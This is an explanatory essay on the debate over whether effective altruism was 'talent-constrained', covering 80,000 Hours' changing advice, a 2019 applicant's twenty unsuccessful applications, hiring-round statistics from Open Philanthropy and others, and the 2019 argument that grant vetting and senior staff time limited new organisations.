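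The result depends heavily on the assumptions. With 30 existing staff, the new person would cost $246,000, about four times the old salary. But with ten existing staff, if the same raise attracted three new people instead of one, each would cost $86,000.

A hire at twice the usual cost may also be worth it. The extra $66,000 a year comes to $198,000 over three years, less than half of the $450,000 at which the median leader had valued keeping a junior hire for that long. The leaders' figure overstates what the next hire is worth, but organisations that believed it had a good reason to try paying more. 80,000 Hours said that an organisation short of people for a role should seriously consider offering a higher salary, but doubted that this would fully solve the problem, partly because salary is only one of the things that motivate people.

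One commenter on the forum wrote that job-seekers kept citing starting salaries at a large, rich organisation as a baseline, which hurt smaller ones. 80,000 Hours replied that it had worried about the same thing when setting its own salaries, and added the point to its article. Another commenter said that organisations tacitly colluding to pay their staff less might also find it harder to recruit and keep them. 80,000 Hours then deleted the new sentence, explaining that the worry had not affected its salary policy in the end and that it did not recommend that other organisations act on it.

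### Short of neither money nor skills

The third of the nine points comes closest to describing an absorption constraint. More money usually makes hiring the tighter limit, so people had come to treat shortages of money and talent as opposites. 80,000 Hours pointed out that an organisation can have both. For example, an organisation might have a simple model that it could repeat widely with little management, but that needed many expensive staff with a rare, hard-to-measure skill. It would welcome a donation and a good applicant equally.

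An organisation can also have neither shortage, as several reported in the 2018 survey. Limited management capacity, the effort of coordinating a larger team, or a lack of insight into its own plan may hold it back instead. An organisation that lacks insight has money and willing applicants but does not yet know what work to give them. GiveWell was in roughly this position in 2013, when it sometimes held off hiring because it lacked suitable tasks.

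The article isn't entirely consistent about management. Its third point separates limited management capacity from a skill shortage, but its first includes people who can run small organisations among the skilled people AI work lacks. Both descriptions can be true of C, which needs experienced managers and could hire one if a good one applied. But if C needs someone who already knows its work and has its director's trust, training elsewhere won't produce that person, and the term "skill bottleneck" would mislead readers much as "talent gap" did.

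### Old advice and new

One passage shows the change in tone. 80,000 Hours wrote in 2017 that jobs at the surveyed organisations weren't for everyone, but that anyone unsure would gain a lot by finding out whether they were a good fit. In October 2018 it repeated this and added that the jobs were "not for most people". In November it told readers that any particular attempt would most likely fail.

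It therefore wanted them to have a backup plan, which the article mentions four times and the 2015 essay never mentions. It said little about what the plan should contain. *Towards better EA career advice*, a forum post that readers were discussing by late November, complained that 80,000 Hours mentioned backup plans only in passing and that its website had almost no concrete advice on making one.

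The advice to look beyond effective altruist organisations was less of a change, since Todd had recommended the civil service, think tanks and academia in 2015. For two years after that, the surveys had drawn attention to vacancies at a small set of nonprofits.

In 2018, 80,000 Hours still advised people who might be a good fit for one of the bottlenecks to consider direct work first, and it rarely thought that earning to give should be their top priority. Its advice to everyone else changed. In his 2015 essay, Todd's reasons for earning to give each described a special situation, such as a love of architecture or a gift for trading. None covered people who simply lacked the skills in demand, and Todd wanted more people to acquire those skills. For people whose skills didn't match, 80,000 Hours now recommended earning to give, along with building career capital (the skills, contacts and credentials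 that put someone in a better position later). It called this a high-impact option.

The November 2018 revision proposed that writers should usually say which skills a field needed most, but it offered no single replacement for the term "talent constraints". In the 2019 leaders survey, which 80,000 Hours helped to run, organisations were still asked to rate how short of talent they were.

Richard Ngo, who worked in AI safety, argued in *The career and the community* (2019) that the new term, "skills-constrained", could be misread in the same way as "talent-constrained", which he called a very misleading phrase. He gave the example of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a new think tank in Washington that excited him largely because its director, Jason Matheny, and his team had excellent networks and credentials and knew how American politics worked. A graduate who heard about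 a skill gap might neglect networks, credentials and political knowledge to study. 80,000 Hours did mention career capital in its article, but Ngo argued that people remember headline phrases better than articles.

### The warnings of April 2019

For five months, the 2015 essay showed no sign that 80,000 Hours had changed its wording. On 16 April 2019, Arden Koehler wrote in *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours’ research that might help with job-search frustrations* (Koehler, 2019) that the November article had come only after the confusion was widespread, and hadn't helped as much as 80,000 Hours might have hoped. Koehler was then doing contract work for 80,000 Hours and planned to join its staff in September.

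Koehler also explained why the original message had been so blunt. Many outsiders still thought effective altruism was all about earning to give, partly because of 80,000 Hours itself, so the organization pushed hard in the other direction. Someone who read about the movement once a year may have needed such a strong message, but regular readers heard it repeatedly, and some concluded that earning to give was a bad choice for almost everyone.

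In the comments, a user called lexande accused 80,000 Hours of repeatedly announcing that its posts saying A had inadvertently led people to believe A, explaining why A was false, and leaving the old posts up. According to lexande, the November article "largely contradicts" both the 2015 essay, which 80,000 Hours still linked from a page meant for new readers, and articles that steered almost all graduates towards research, policy or effective altruist organisations. Rob Wiblin replied that the essay and the November article did offer different views, having come out three years apart, and that the essay now had a disclaimer. His colleague Howie Lempel clarified that he had added it that day, 18 April, after lexande's complaint. Wiblin thought "largely contradicts" was an exaggeration for one of the other articles, on high-impact careers, where he saw a shift in emphasis.

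80,000 Hours put the same warning at the top of the 2015 essay and of its 2017 and 2018 survey reports. It said that the term "talent gaps" had caused some confusion, that it was much more useful to talk about specific skills, and that each page might mislead anyone who didn't also read the clarifications. Lexande would have preferred 80,000 Hours to take down outdated pages. Wiblin answered that reviewing old material took time away from writing up current views, and that for now he would rather add disclaimers. A student who had recently used the site's career guide called the effect of such notes "a little bizarre", because she felt obliged to read a page and then disregard it.

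*Using your career to help solve the world's most pressing problems*, a forum announcement by 80,000 Hours on 1 May 2019, introduced a "Key ideas" page that covered the organisation's ethical views, neglected problems, promising career paths and general career strategy, in that order. The page replaced an older career guide, which 80,000 Hours later rewrote and brought back (80,000 Hours, 2023). In *A new cause general career planning process*, 80,000 Hours later said that "Key ideas" had emphasised specific problems and paths over general advice, though it had always intended to cover both. That emphasis suited the November 2018 call for precision, but it offered less to people who fitted none of the paths.

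### Clarification or retreat?

There is good evidence that 80,000 Hours was only restating what it had always meant. Todd's 2015 definition refers to "a type of talent, X", and a few paragraphs earlier he described the bottleneck as finding people with a specific skill set. He also listed a drawback of talent gaps, which is that only a fraction of people can fill each one. In *Is EA bottlenecked*, the critic agent18 also saw continuity, but complained that 80,000 Hours seemed to have held the same position since 2015 and doubted that clarifying the term had made any difference.

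Other passages are harder to reconcile with this. In a speculative and hedged footnote to the essay, Todd suggested that a scarcity of trusted people could make the world "in a sense, generally talent constrained", whereas the November article says that 80,000 Hours' priority problems are not talent-constrained in general. The 2017 survey asked leaders how short of talent they were without asking which kind, and reported the average among its key figures. The report also included a long table of particular skills, but a reader who stopped at the averages would have learned only that organisations needed talent.

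The definition had also loosened. In November 2018, 80,000 Hours said that it and others sometimes called an organisation talent-constrained if someone who could take a reasonably important job there would typically contribute more by doing so than by earning to give. This version doesn't specify a type of talent, and it compares the job with what the person could donate instead of with their salary. A footnote to the article explains the problem. Suppose one organisation needs a chief operating officer and another needs a community organiser, both have plenty of money, and each hire would do $400,000 of good a year (the figures are invented). The chief operating officer could donate $500,000 a year from a corporate job, and the organiser $20,000. By the looser definition, only the second organisation is short of talent, though both would lose the same amount if the post stayed empty. Todd's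 original definition counts both as short of talent, because an extra salary's worth of money would do little for either.

The dispute came up again after Raemon (2021), in *Mentorship, Management, and Mysterious Old Wizards*, used it as an example of how careful writing gets compressed. In Raemon's account, 80,000 Hours published a nuanced article about talent gaps, people shortened it to "EA is talent constrained" and repeated that without a link, and many came to believe that the movement needed pretty talented people when it needed very specific talents. One reader objected that the phrase was also in the official surveys, so people hadn't distorted the message. Another argued that even the 2015 essay fitted a need for "lots of generally talented people" better than a need for specific talents, since it called for less earning to give and clearly favoured having more than 20% of the movement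 in direct work. That reader also recalled that acquaintances who got career advice in those years were all told to do direct work, typically operations at effective altruist organisations. Raemon conceded that the essay could have been clearer and that 80,000 Hours had probably communicated poorly elsewhere.

The second reader was wrong about the figure, because the essay gave no percentage and only disputed a post recommending that 50 to 80% of people earn to give, but the underlying point is still good. Todd listed about two dozen kinds of people whom various causes needed, and thought that everyone working on talent gaps should be doing something different. Each gap was narrow, but together they seemed to have room for a large share of the movement. By November 2018, 80,000 Hours was saying that its priority paths required a fairly narrow set of skills and that most attempts to enter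 them would fail. It had clarified what a talent gap is, but it had also become less optimistic about how many of its readers could expect to fill one. Wiblin came close to conceding this in April, when he said that the November article was partly meant to make clearer how many people would find it hard to get into a priority path quickly.

Todd later gave an account that fits neither description well. In 80,000 Hours' 2020 interview, he said that in the second stage of its history, the movement especially needed more talented people who were willing to work on whatever seemed most pressing. In the third, which he thought it had reached by 2020, the main bottlenecks were organisational capacity, infrastructure and management to help train people, along with specialist skills that people could use straight away. If that is right, a general call for talent was good advice for a while and then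 became outdated. The large numbers of applications for posts that had once been hard to fill support this account. But it is hard to reconcile with the view that "talent" had meant particular skills all along.

Ngo had no strong opinion on whether 80,000 Hours had been saying the correct thing from the start. He doubted that a few articles could have misled committed members who had spent hundreds of hours discussing careers. He had once been fairly sure that getting into AI safety would be easy, but he couldn't recall reading that in anything by 80,000 Hours. He had picked up the idea mostly from the other students around him.

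## The applicant with twenty rejections and the evidence from hiring rounds

In February 2019, three months after 80,000 Hours published its correction, a pseudonymous writer who had believed the earlier message posted *After one year of applying for EA jobs* on the EA Forum. The writer reported applying for 20 positions in 12 months without receiving an offer. All of them concerned the long-term future, movement-building or supporting work such as grantmaking, so the writer warned that the experience might not carry over to global health or animal welfare.

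The applicant had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and published eight peer-reviewed papers while studying. The applicant knew several people with similar records who had each applied for at least five jobs in the movement without getting one.

Not all 20 applications ended in a rejection. The applicant gave the hours for each one, and they add up as follows.

| Outcome | Applications | Hours |
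|---|---|---|
| No offer after the final stage | 5 | 99 |
| Rejected at another stage (including one grant application) | 10 | 163 |
| Employer hired nobody or never replied | 2 | 11 |
| Applicant withdrew | 3 | 25 |
| Total | 20 | 298 |

That is about seven and a half working weeks. The applicant guessed that the true total was roughly double, counting time spent finding positions, choosing between them and looking into visas. They received some payment for their time in four of the 20 processes.

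Competition between applicants added to the time they spent applying. Open Philanthropy told candidates that people had historically spent two to eight hours on one test, but it set no time limit. The applicant spent 16 hours, and three acquaintances spent 8, 16 and 24. Each had a good reason to work longer, since a better answer might beat a rival's, but the extra work did not increase the number of jobs.

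In the post, the applicant imagined the movement telling the reader that it badly needed people and then, 20 applications later, explaining that "we meant capable people". The applicant stressed that nobody had literally said this, but many readers recognised the feeling, and within about a year the post had the highest score of any on the forum.

### What other applicants reported

A recent graduate of one of the world's top ten or so universities replied that they had made more than 20 unsuccessful applications in seven months, and that this had worsened their depression and anxiety. People who got jobs had also spent a lot of time applying. One logged about 101 hours on applications in 2018 before joining a research programme at the Future of Humanity Institute, and said this was possible only because they had over $10,000 in savings and could move back in with their parents. Another spent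 about 70 hours on roughly ten roles, plus 60 hours on a trial at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which hired them. Employers paid this person about $3,000 in total.

People volunteered these stories, and one reader pointed out that someone who writes such a post is more likely to be an outlier than a typical case. Another noted that long searches are normal elsewhere, since scientists may apply for more than 50 professorships and spend over 100 hours on the applications. The comparison is fair for the hours, but aspiring professors generally know that the odds are poor, while this applicant had expected to find a job easily.

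In the comments, a reader named Kevin, who had failed to get career coaching from 80,000 Hours, wondered why it had only about two coaches. Howie Lempel of 80,000 Hours replied, repeating the admission about "talent gaps" and pointing to the November article. He said the organisation could coach only a small fraction of those who asked. It hoped to add coaches that year, but good ones were hard to find, and hiring and training them took time away from its other work. He added that the people it turned away were not "wandering in the dark", since many were already on their way to excellent careers. Kevin disagreed. He had spent about a year on media advocacy without knowing that 80,000 Hours had reservations about it, and thought a single conversation could have saved him much of that time.

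### From "the movement needs talent" to "I should apply there first"

The applicant's reasoning, as they later explained it in the comments, can be written as a chain:

1. The movement needs talented people.
2. I am talented.
3. So one of its organisations will hire me.
4. So I should apply to those organisations first.

The opening claim is true only of particular kinds of talent. Todd's 2015 definition allowed for this, but the essay's title did not. Even when 80,000 Hours named a skill, it could make the need sound very broad. *A naive analysis on if EA is Talent constrained* (2020), by the forum user agent18, lists several of its headlines, including one from June 2017 saying the world desperately needed AI strategists and one from March 2018 calling operations management one of the movement's biggest bottlenecks. The applicant had just begun searching when the operations article came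 out, and went on to apply for several operations jobs. A year after publishing the article, 80,000 Hours marked it as somewhat out of date.

The second step goes wrong when "talented" means clever and hard-working in one sentence and able to do a specific job in the next. A high rank in medical school is good evidence only of being clever and hard-working. 80,000 Hours' correction addressed this mistake, but the mistake does not fully explain this applicant's rejections. When they reached the last stage, they usually got feedback, which was usually that they would have passed the hiring bar but someone else was better. In those cases the applicant had the right skills, but the employer had only one job to fill.

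That is why the third step fails even for someone with the right skills. Employers needed more people than they had vacancies for, because limited management time and caution about growth kept the number of vacancies low. 80,000 Hours had estimated in October 2018 that under 10% of applications succeeded. The table shows the probability of getting no offer from 17 applications, the number that the applicant did not abandon, if each has the same chance of success and the results are independent.

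| Chance of an offer per application | Chance of no offer from 17 |
|---|---|
| 2% | 71% |
| 5% | 42% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 20% | 2% |

Someone with a 10% chance of success at each of seventeen applications would still have about a one in six chance of being rejected every time. The risk would be higher if the same thing put off every employer, such as a lack of work experience outside research and hospitals. Seventeen rejections are therefore weak evidence that a person is no good, although they can easily feel like proof.

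Readers had some encouragement to believe the third step. 80,000 Hours had written, in a sentence that agent18 later criticised, that people who got involved and proved their general competence had "a decent chance" of finding a role, whatever their qualifications. Some senior staff in the movement were surprised to hear that the applicant had not received an offer elsewhere. More than one person seriously encouraged the applicant to apply to be Open Philanthropy's chief operating officer, a job that went to someone who had run operations for Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. The applicant also read too much into personalised invitations to apply, and a friend described one as almost a job offer. The clearest warnings came in October and November 2018, when the search was two-thirds over.

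The last step would be doubtful even if the jobs had been easy to get. The applicant thought only a few of them were clearly better than working on biosecurity or taking a master's degree in machine learning. They applied because these were the jobs they heard about. 80,000 Hours emailed them about vacancies in the movement but never about one in biosecurity. That field was large, and they would have had to work out which employers were good. A job at a well-known organisation would also have let them contribute immediately and feel that they had made it.

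A commenter suggested another reason. Advisers tended to agree that a job at a leading organisation was excellent and to disagree about everything else, so applying there looked like the safest choice. The applicant had data on this, having sent the same list of options to ten well-informed people. Six of them ranked the research analyst job at Open Philanthropy first, a job that hundreds of other people also wanted. The ten split almost evenly over the other three options, with 3.5 preferring management at an effective altruist organisation, 3.5 the machine learning degree and 3 biosecurity.

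The applicant called the misunderstanding "clearly my fault", which seems too harsh. They had been to several of the movement's conferences, talked to dozens of people and read most of 80,000 Hours' advice. They also guessed that around half of the organisations they applied to were surprised by how strong the applicants were. If employers did not know how competitive their own jobs had become, an applicant could hardly have learned it from them.

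### Five hires from more than a hundred strong candidates

Open Philanthropy's research analyst round is the best documented of those the applicant entered. Luke Muehlhauser described it in *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* (March 2019). After a résumé screen, candidates did three tests at home and an interview, and the best of them did a three-month trial in person. Open Philanthropy paid candidates for the tests. It gave those on trial a salary and health insurance, plus three months' severance if it did not hire them.

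| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Very strong résumé and apparent commitment to the mission | More than 100 |
| Best results on the tests | 58 |
| Invited to a trial | 17 |
| Took part in the trial | 12 |
| Hired | 5 |

Four of the five came through the trial. The fifth did so well on the tests that Open Philanthropy waived the trial. Muehlhauser gave no total for applications, but one candidate recalled many hundreds.

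Muehlhauser concluded that the talent pool was strong and that Open Philanthropy's ability to assess and use it was weak. Much of the work was new, so there were no finished examples to show people, and the staff usually couldn't tell who would be a good fit until about two months into the trial. He suspected that several of the people they had not taken on could excel there in the future. Of the three imaginary organisations, Open Philanthropy looks like C, which has money and applicants but can't take on more people.

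His figures also give a good reason to encourage people to apply. He thought it plausible that three of the five hires, and about a quarter of the 58 applicants who did best on the tests, would not have applied without Open Philanthropy's urging. A blunt message that these jobs are nearly impossible to get might have put off people it ended up hiring. None of the 58 came from approaches to strangers, and 90% had heard about the job from several sources in Open Philanthropy's existing networks.

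In the comments on the applicant's post, Muehlhauser wrote that getting a job at the leading organisations had become a lot harder over the past couple of years, and that many people, including himself to some extent, had not realised this until very recently. His comment supports Todd's later view that a general call for talent was right for a time and then went out of date. It also suggests that employers could keep reporting a shortage after conditions had changed.

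The evidence from a smaller round was more mixed. The Effective Altruism Foundation in Berlin advertised for an operations analyst and a research analyst, and described the results on the EA Forum. It received 66 applications in two weeks, made two offers and gave a third person an extended trial. The typical candidate was a worse fit than the foundation had expected, but the best candidates were a better fit than expected. Two of the four people who reached the trial week had applied only after the foundation persuaded them to. The round took about 400 hours of staff time, or 200 for each offer.

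### How many people wanted these jobs

Single hiring rounds can be unusual, but Rethink Charity (2019) surveyed the wider movement, asking people what kept them from becoming more involved. Of 1,756 respondents, 514 (29%) said there were not enough job opportunities that seemed a good fit for them, and 410 (23%) said it was too hard to get a job at an effective altruist organisation. Both were among the four most common barriers. The first answer is ambiguous, since people may see too few suitable jobs either because they lack the skills in demand or because there are few vacancies.

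The same survey found 207 people working at effective altruist organisations and about three times as many, 607, who hoped to but never had. Most of those 207 jobs were not vacant. Of the 688 people who planned a career at one of these organisations, 147 listed no other plan.

Many people also had the skills that leaders had asked for, at least on paper. Of the 1,206 people who described their experience, 462 (38%) had at least three years of work or graduate study in one of the most wanted areas, including 214 in management. But three years is not much experience for someone who has to run a team, so experienced managers may still have been scarce. People who had worked at the organisations were more likely to have management experience than those hoping to join (31% against 21%).

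Offer rates from a later period suggest that applicants' chances stayed low. In 2022 the Centre for Effective Altruism analysed 12 of the 34 roles in its recruitment records since January 2021, leaving out the others for reasons such as rounds still being open. Seven of the 12 were normal hiring rounds, with an average of 54 applications each. The other five invited people to register interest in jobs the Centre was not actively trying to fill, and led to no hires.

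The Centre for Effective Altruism originally reported that it hired 2.4% of applicants in its normal rounds. A commenter calculated 1.85% by dividing seven hires by 378 applications (7 × 54). The published figure was higher because it left out a round that had ended without a hire. The Centre agreed that the lower figure was more useful and updated the post. The commenter also wanted to include expressions of interest, which would lower the rate to 1.1%. That seems less reasonable, because the Centre contacted the people who had registered when a real vacancy came up, so registering was closer to joining a mailing list than to applying for a job.

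The two sides never fully agreed on how these odds compared with those elsewhere. The Centre for Effective Altruism had compared its search for a product manager with data on similar jobs at technology companies, and at first summarised the chance of an offer as similar. The commenter compared offers at each stage.

| Offers as a share of | Centre for Effective Altruism | Technology companies |
|---|---|---|
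| All applicants | 2% | 9% |
| Those who passed the first screening | 4% | 17% |
| Those who reached a late interview | 14% | 40% |

The Centre for Effective Altruism answered that the number of applicants depends heavily on advertising. Its first search for a product manager drew 52 people. The next was advertised on job boards outside the movement and drew 113, though the standards had not changed. The Centre's applicants were probably less experienced too, since none of the finalists in the first search had held the title of product manager. The Centre still deleted the sentence from its summary. The commenter was right that each application was less likely to produce an offer, which is what an applicant wants to know. But the low rate of offers does not show that the Centre demanded more than other employers did.

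### Testing the claim against hiring rounds

By March 2020, agent18 could test the talent claim against public accounts of hiring. agent18 had read 80,000 Hours for years, had taken a year-long online course in data science, and was about to study statistics to apply for research jobs. *A naive analysis on if EA is Talent constrained* treats an organisation as short of a talent if it is actively hiring but can't find people who have it. It argues that neither Open Philanthropy nor the Effective Altruism Foundation was short of general researchers by this definition. Applications for the 15 to 20 places on Charity Entrepreneurship's training programme had risen from 140 to about 2,000 in a year. The only clear shortage agent18 found was of people who could work out which questions AI policy researchers should ask.

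The analysis rightly compares what employers said in surveys with what happened when they advertised a job, and it correctly points out that something other than talent was limiting Open Philanthropy. But it assumes that Open Philanthropy had wanted five analysts and found them. Muehlhauser reported only that it hired five, and he described how hard it was to take on more.

The sharpest criticism came from a reader whose comments agent18 printed below the text. The reader objected that agent18 was testing one claim with two kinds of evidence, opinions from surveys and rejection rates from hiring rounds, which can't both settle it. The reader also argued that a shortage means little unless one states a price. People who say there are no onions mean that there are none at, say, 10 rupees a kilo. The reader asked whether an organisation desperate for researchers had tried doubling the salary,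 and whether one that couldn't afford to was in fact short of money. Naik had raised the same question in 2014, and hiring rounds can't settle it either, because a round shows who applied at one salary. agent18 later added a note saying that they had "horribly failed to think 'concretely'" in the essay.

A member of 80,000 Hours' staff replied that organisations working on the long-term future were the most short of skills, and that a large number of applicants was weak evidence of whether an employer had a shortage, because the people it hired might still be much better than the rest, or it might want to hire more people than it could. agent18 answered that the evidence was the number still in the running after several rounds of tests, not the number who applied. That is a better measure, and for Open Philanthropy it supports agent18's position. The staff member also said that hundreds of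 people could take useful jobs in government and academia, but none of these hiring rounds covered those vacancies.

### The same complaint in 2024 and 2025

The complaint was still being made in April 2024, when *On failing to get EA jobs* asked organisations to publish statistics on past hiring rounds and to be franker about their requirements. Some organisations said they did not require a degree but in practice mostly hired people with PhDs.

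Siobhan Ball (2025), in *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?*, reported making about 25 applications since January of that year. Every vacancy had drawn hundreds of candidates, and one at Open Philanthropy had drawn more than 1,200. She argued that most of the jobs were ordinary ones, such as communications or fundraising, which many applicants could do well, so organisations could save the cost of an open round by hiring someone they already knew to be good. She also worried that applicants who felt misled, rather than beaten by a better candidate, would lose faith in the movement.

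A hiring manager replied that personal networks favour people similar to those already in them, so open rounds are fairer. Ball answered that she had meant professional networks, and candidates whom people she trusted considered very competent. Bella, who worked at 80,000 Hours, had run five hiring rounds there, each with 91 to 137 applicants. She would not discourage unsure people from applying, because some excellent candidates underrate themselves. Her colleague Conor argued that even if the movement had enough people, the problems it works on needed more. This may well be true, but it doesn't address whether organisations can hire the people who apply.

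Ball's strongest point was her doubt that the best candidate for a typical job was enough better than the next to justify the cost of a long search. Another commenter added that employers can't measure the difference very accurately. Even the SAT, a long and carefully designed American college entrance exam, has a margin of error of 40 to 45 points when comparing two students on a section scored from 200 to 800. Hiring tests have fewer questions and more subjective marking, so an employer that ran the same round five times might get three or four different winners. Two other commenters countered that a bad hire can cost more than a thorough search, and one put the cost at three to five times that of a hiring round.

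Many others were in Ball's position. One man with three PhDs, a co-founder of the movement's Belgian branch, had applied for almost 50 positions at 30 organisations without success. In May 2026, a forum post titled *Why I won't wait for my dream EA role* still linked back to the applicant of 2019.

### What a count of applicants leaves out

The 1,200 applications don't rule out a shortage of talent. One of Ball's commenters was sure that more than 800 of them were worthless, because software now makes it easy to apply for everything. The same people are also counted in many hiring rounds. Suppose 500 people want 100 jobs. If each person applies for four, the average job gets 20 applications, and if each applies for 20, it gets 100. The second case looks five times as competitive, although there are five people per job in both. Discouraged applicants who apply more widely therefore make the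 figures look worse for everyone.

A count also can't distinguish an employer like A, if none of its applicants can do the job, from one like C, which has many capable applicants but no room for them. The useful number is how many rejected applicants an employer would have hired if it could have taken on more people. Muehlhauser's account comes close to giving this number, as does the feedback the 2019 applicant received after final interviews.

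Another useful sign of a shortage is how often employers have to re-advertise a job. Lauren, who worked on careers in animal advocacy, gave figures for this in reply to Ball. Her organisation had published about 3,000 jobs between 2021 and 2024. Employers re-advertised 18% of the 380 or so that it considered especially valuable, but only 2.5% of the others. This is better evidence of a shortage than the applicant counts, although some of those employers may have been offering too little money or asking too much of applicants. Lauren did not think it proved Ball wrong. She agreed that the field had more talented people than important jobs for them, and her organisation had started to promote donating and policy work as well.

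## The 2019 argument that vetting and senior time were the limit

Until early 2019, people mostly argued about why organisations did not hire more of their capable applicants. That March, two posts on the EA Forum discussed why the movement had so few new organisations for those applicants to work in.

Jan Kulveit's *What to do with people?* (2019) started from a remark by the grantmaker Nick Beckstead on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Beckstead thought the movement had no good way to use large numbers of people. Teach For America does, because it trains talented graduates to work on one problem, American education, and has an obvious role for each of them. The closest equivalent in effective altruism was earning to give.

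Kulveit proposed what he called a "hierarchical networked structure", in which people split a large task into parts and find a group for each part, and each group can split its part further. He did not mean a chain of command. A central team would find it hard to coordinate 200 local groups, for example, but it can work with 5 to 25 regional coordinators who each look after some of the groups.

Kulveit applied the same idea to career advice. 80,000 Hours concentrated its coaching on a few kinds of people, such as machine learning PhDs, so nearly everyone else had to rely on its website. Dozens of professional organisers of local groups also gave career advice, but they mostly had to rediscover what 80,000 Hours already knew. Kulveit suggested writing that knowledge down for them. He guessed that a layered system could help about 100 times as many people as one organisation that looked only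 for the most promising few.

Kulveit thought the movement put too much emphasis on prioritisation. He argued that when several hundred people with similar educations and skills each look for the single best job, they all apply to be a research analyst at Open Philanthropy. He estimated that candidates collectively spent years of work competing for some jobs. This is plausible, since the 12 three-month trials in Open Philanthropy's 2018 hiring round alone add up to three years.

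Several readers doubted that the plan would create jobs. One, Moses, thought Kulveit could drop the hierarchy and just say that about a hundred people needed a manager for every one willing to manage others. Moses told job-seekers to start their own projects, but lexande replied that most people lack the skills to manage themselves. Raemon agreed that the movement needed more structure, but pointed out that the lack of structure was stopping people from building it. Kulveit's plan needed experienced organisers, who were already scarce.

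Another reader warned that volunteers are unreliable and that GiveWell had had trouble with them. Kulveit answered that it matters how much attention someone can give to coordination. He wrote that ten volunteers who each give a tenth of their time achieve much less than six such volunteers plus a coordinator who gives 40%. Both teams put in the equivalent of one full-time job.

Peter Hurford asked whether earning to give couldn't already make use of any number of people. Kulveit asked in reply how many more effective projects there would be if Open Philanthropy had another $1 billion. Hurford gave no estimate, but said that for someone who couldn't get a job in the movement, earning to give was a lot better than feeling dejected. In a separate exchange, he agreed with another reader that GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor people, could probably take hundreds of millions or even billions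 of dollars. That gives people who care most about global poverty a good reason to donate, but it doesn't apply to causes where donors had run out of projects they trusted.

Vaidehi Agarwalla wrote in 2022 that Kulveit's post was one reason she started the Local Career Advice Network, which collected the best available career advice for organisers of local groups. She thought the movement was moving towards the structure he described, but slowly, because coordination is hard.

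### Ten to twenty organisations waiting for money

Three days after Kulveit's post, Toon Alfrink published *EA is vetting-constrained*. He posted it anonymously because he was criticising funders who might support projects he was involved in, and identified himself only after readers had responded well.

Alfrink was puzzled that the movement had both billions of dollars and a surplus of talented people looking for work. He estimated that at least 10 to 20 early-stage organisations would gladly use that money to hire those people, and he personally knew at least five of the founders. If each organisation had hired five people, a number chosen here only for illustration, they would have created 50 to 100 jobs. 80,000 Hours had estimated that the established organisations together opened 20 to 40 positions a year. Alfrink's claim therefore mattered a lot if it was right, but he had no independent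 evidence that the projects were good.

He saw the problem as one of delegation. Anyone who hands over part of a task needs a way to tell whether the other person can do it. Companies review their employees' work, and academics rely on prestige. Effective altruist organisations either hired people directly or left grantmakers to judge proposals from founders.

Alfrink offered two hypotheses for why so few new organisations got money:

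- **High standards.** Grantmakers think the new projects aren't good enough and would do damage, perhaps by harming the movement's reputation.
- **A vetting bottleneck.** Grantmakers are too few to find out whether a project is good enough, so the safe choice is to wait or to fund an established organisation.

He thought both were probably true to some extent, and his impression was that standards were too high. But he argued that the pattern of grants looked wrong whatever the right standard was, because it would be very surprising if every established organisation used an extra dollar better than every new one.

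His evidence was mostly anecdotal. One funder rejected a start-up after an interview, saying that it lacked the expertise to evaluate such projects and so relied more on references. Another start-up approached at least four funders. Three deferred to the fourth, which promised a decision in November, then December, then after the holidays, and still had not replied by March. It had mentioned that it lacked the capacity to review the application properly.

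Alfrink also looked at EA Funds, which lets donors leave the choice of grants to expert managers. Its August 2018 grants went to established organisations, and the manager suggested that they might spend the money on things like childcare and better electronics. A reader pointed out that the next two rounds had included newer projects. Another suspected that the earlier grants were conventional mainly because one manager, Beckstead, had too little time, which would support Alfrink's second hypothesis.

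The two start-up stories point to somewhat different problems. In the first, the funder lacked expertise, so more staff with the same background would not have helped. In the second, only one of the four funders was willing to decide, so the start-up was in effect waiting on a single funder.

### What the grantmakers said

Denise Melchin, who managed the EA Meta Fund, gave the only real numbers in the discussion. The fund supported movement building. It had previously found grantees through personal contacts and had just invited applications for the first time. It received far fewer than she expected, and she would have had time to vet more. The fund accepted about a quarter of the applications. She was reasonably confident that about half were not good enough, and the remaining quarter were borderline.

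Melchin concluded that her area was held back by a lack of mentoring and active outreach, not by vetting. A year later she said this was still true, with only about 12 applications per round. If the fund still accepted a quarter of them, it was making about three such grants per round. But she said other areas were different. A low number of applications also doesn't show how many founders had given up on applying.

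Claire Zabel, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, thought Alfrink was roughly right but that "vetting" was not quite the right word. Open Philanthropy had already made some of the easy grants, and each additional one took more effort. Sometimes the case was confusing or nobody knew the applicants. Sometimes the team was inexperienced and needed advice, or was working on something Open Philanthropy did not think would meet its goals. Often the applicant had only a vague idea and needed help refining it and finding a team. She wanted the movement to produce more experienced grantmakers and mentors.

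Kulveit thought the scarcest resource was the time of senior people with expert knowledge and good judgement, at least for projects on AI and the long-term future. A grantmaker who gets an ambitious proposal often has to ask a specialist, and even junior specialists hesitate to endorse it. Few people have the final say, and they are busy with other work. More grantmakers would therefore help less than one might expect. He was working on a system that borrowed ideas from academic peer review to make better use of the experts' time.

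One reader doubted that funders needed so much expertise. Venture capitalists are rarely leading experts in the fields they invest in and rely heavily on their opinion of the founders. The reader had found that many funders in effective altruism did the same. The comparison works well for a simple service but less well for research, where a capable team can spend years on a useless question.

Another reader argued that a shortage of vetting depends on the standard, since a fund that accepts everything needs no vetting and a fund with impossibly high standards can never do enough. This reader thought standards were too high and urged funders to defer to one another less, arguing that having only one venture capital firm in Silicon Valley would be terrible for start-ups. Zabel suspected that lowering Open Philanthropy's bar would be bad for the world, but wrote that she did not want to explain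 why and could not easily do so. Outsiders therefore could not check whether the bar was in the right place, which left the choice between Alfrink's two hypotheses unresolved.

Readers suggested several ways to get more judges. One recommended donor lotteries, in which people pool their donations and a random winner decides where all the money goes. If 100 people each put $10,000 into one of ten lotteries, ten winners would have $100,000 each, enough to fund a new organisation for a year. The winners would also get practice in judging projects. Another idea was a shared application form, so that a project rejected by one funder would reach the others. A co-organiser of the EA Angel Group, a network of individual donors, had tried to arrange something similar with the grant programme EA Grants, but discussions had been delayed by about five months.

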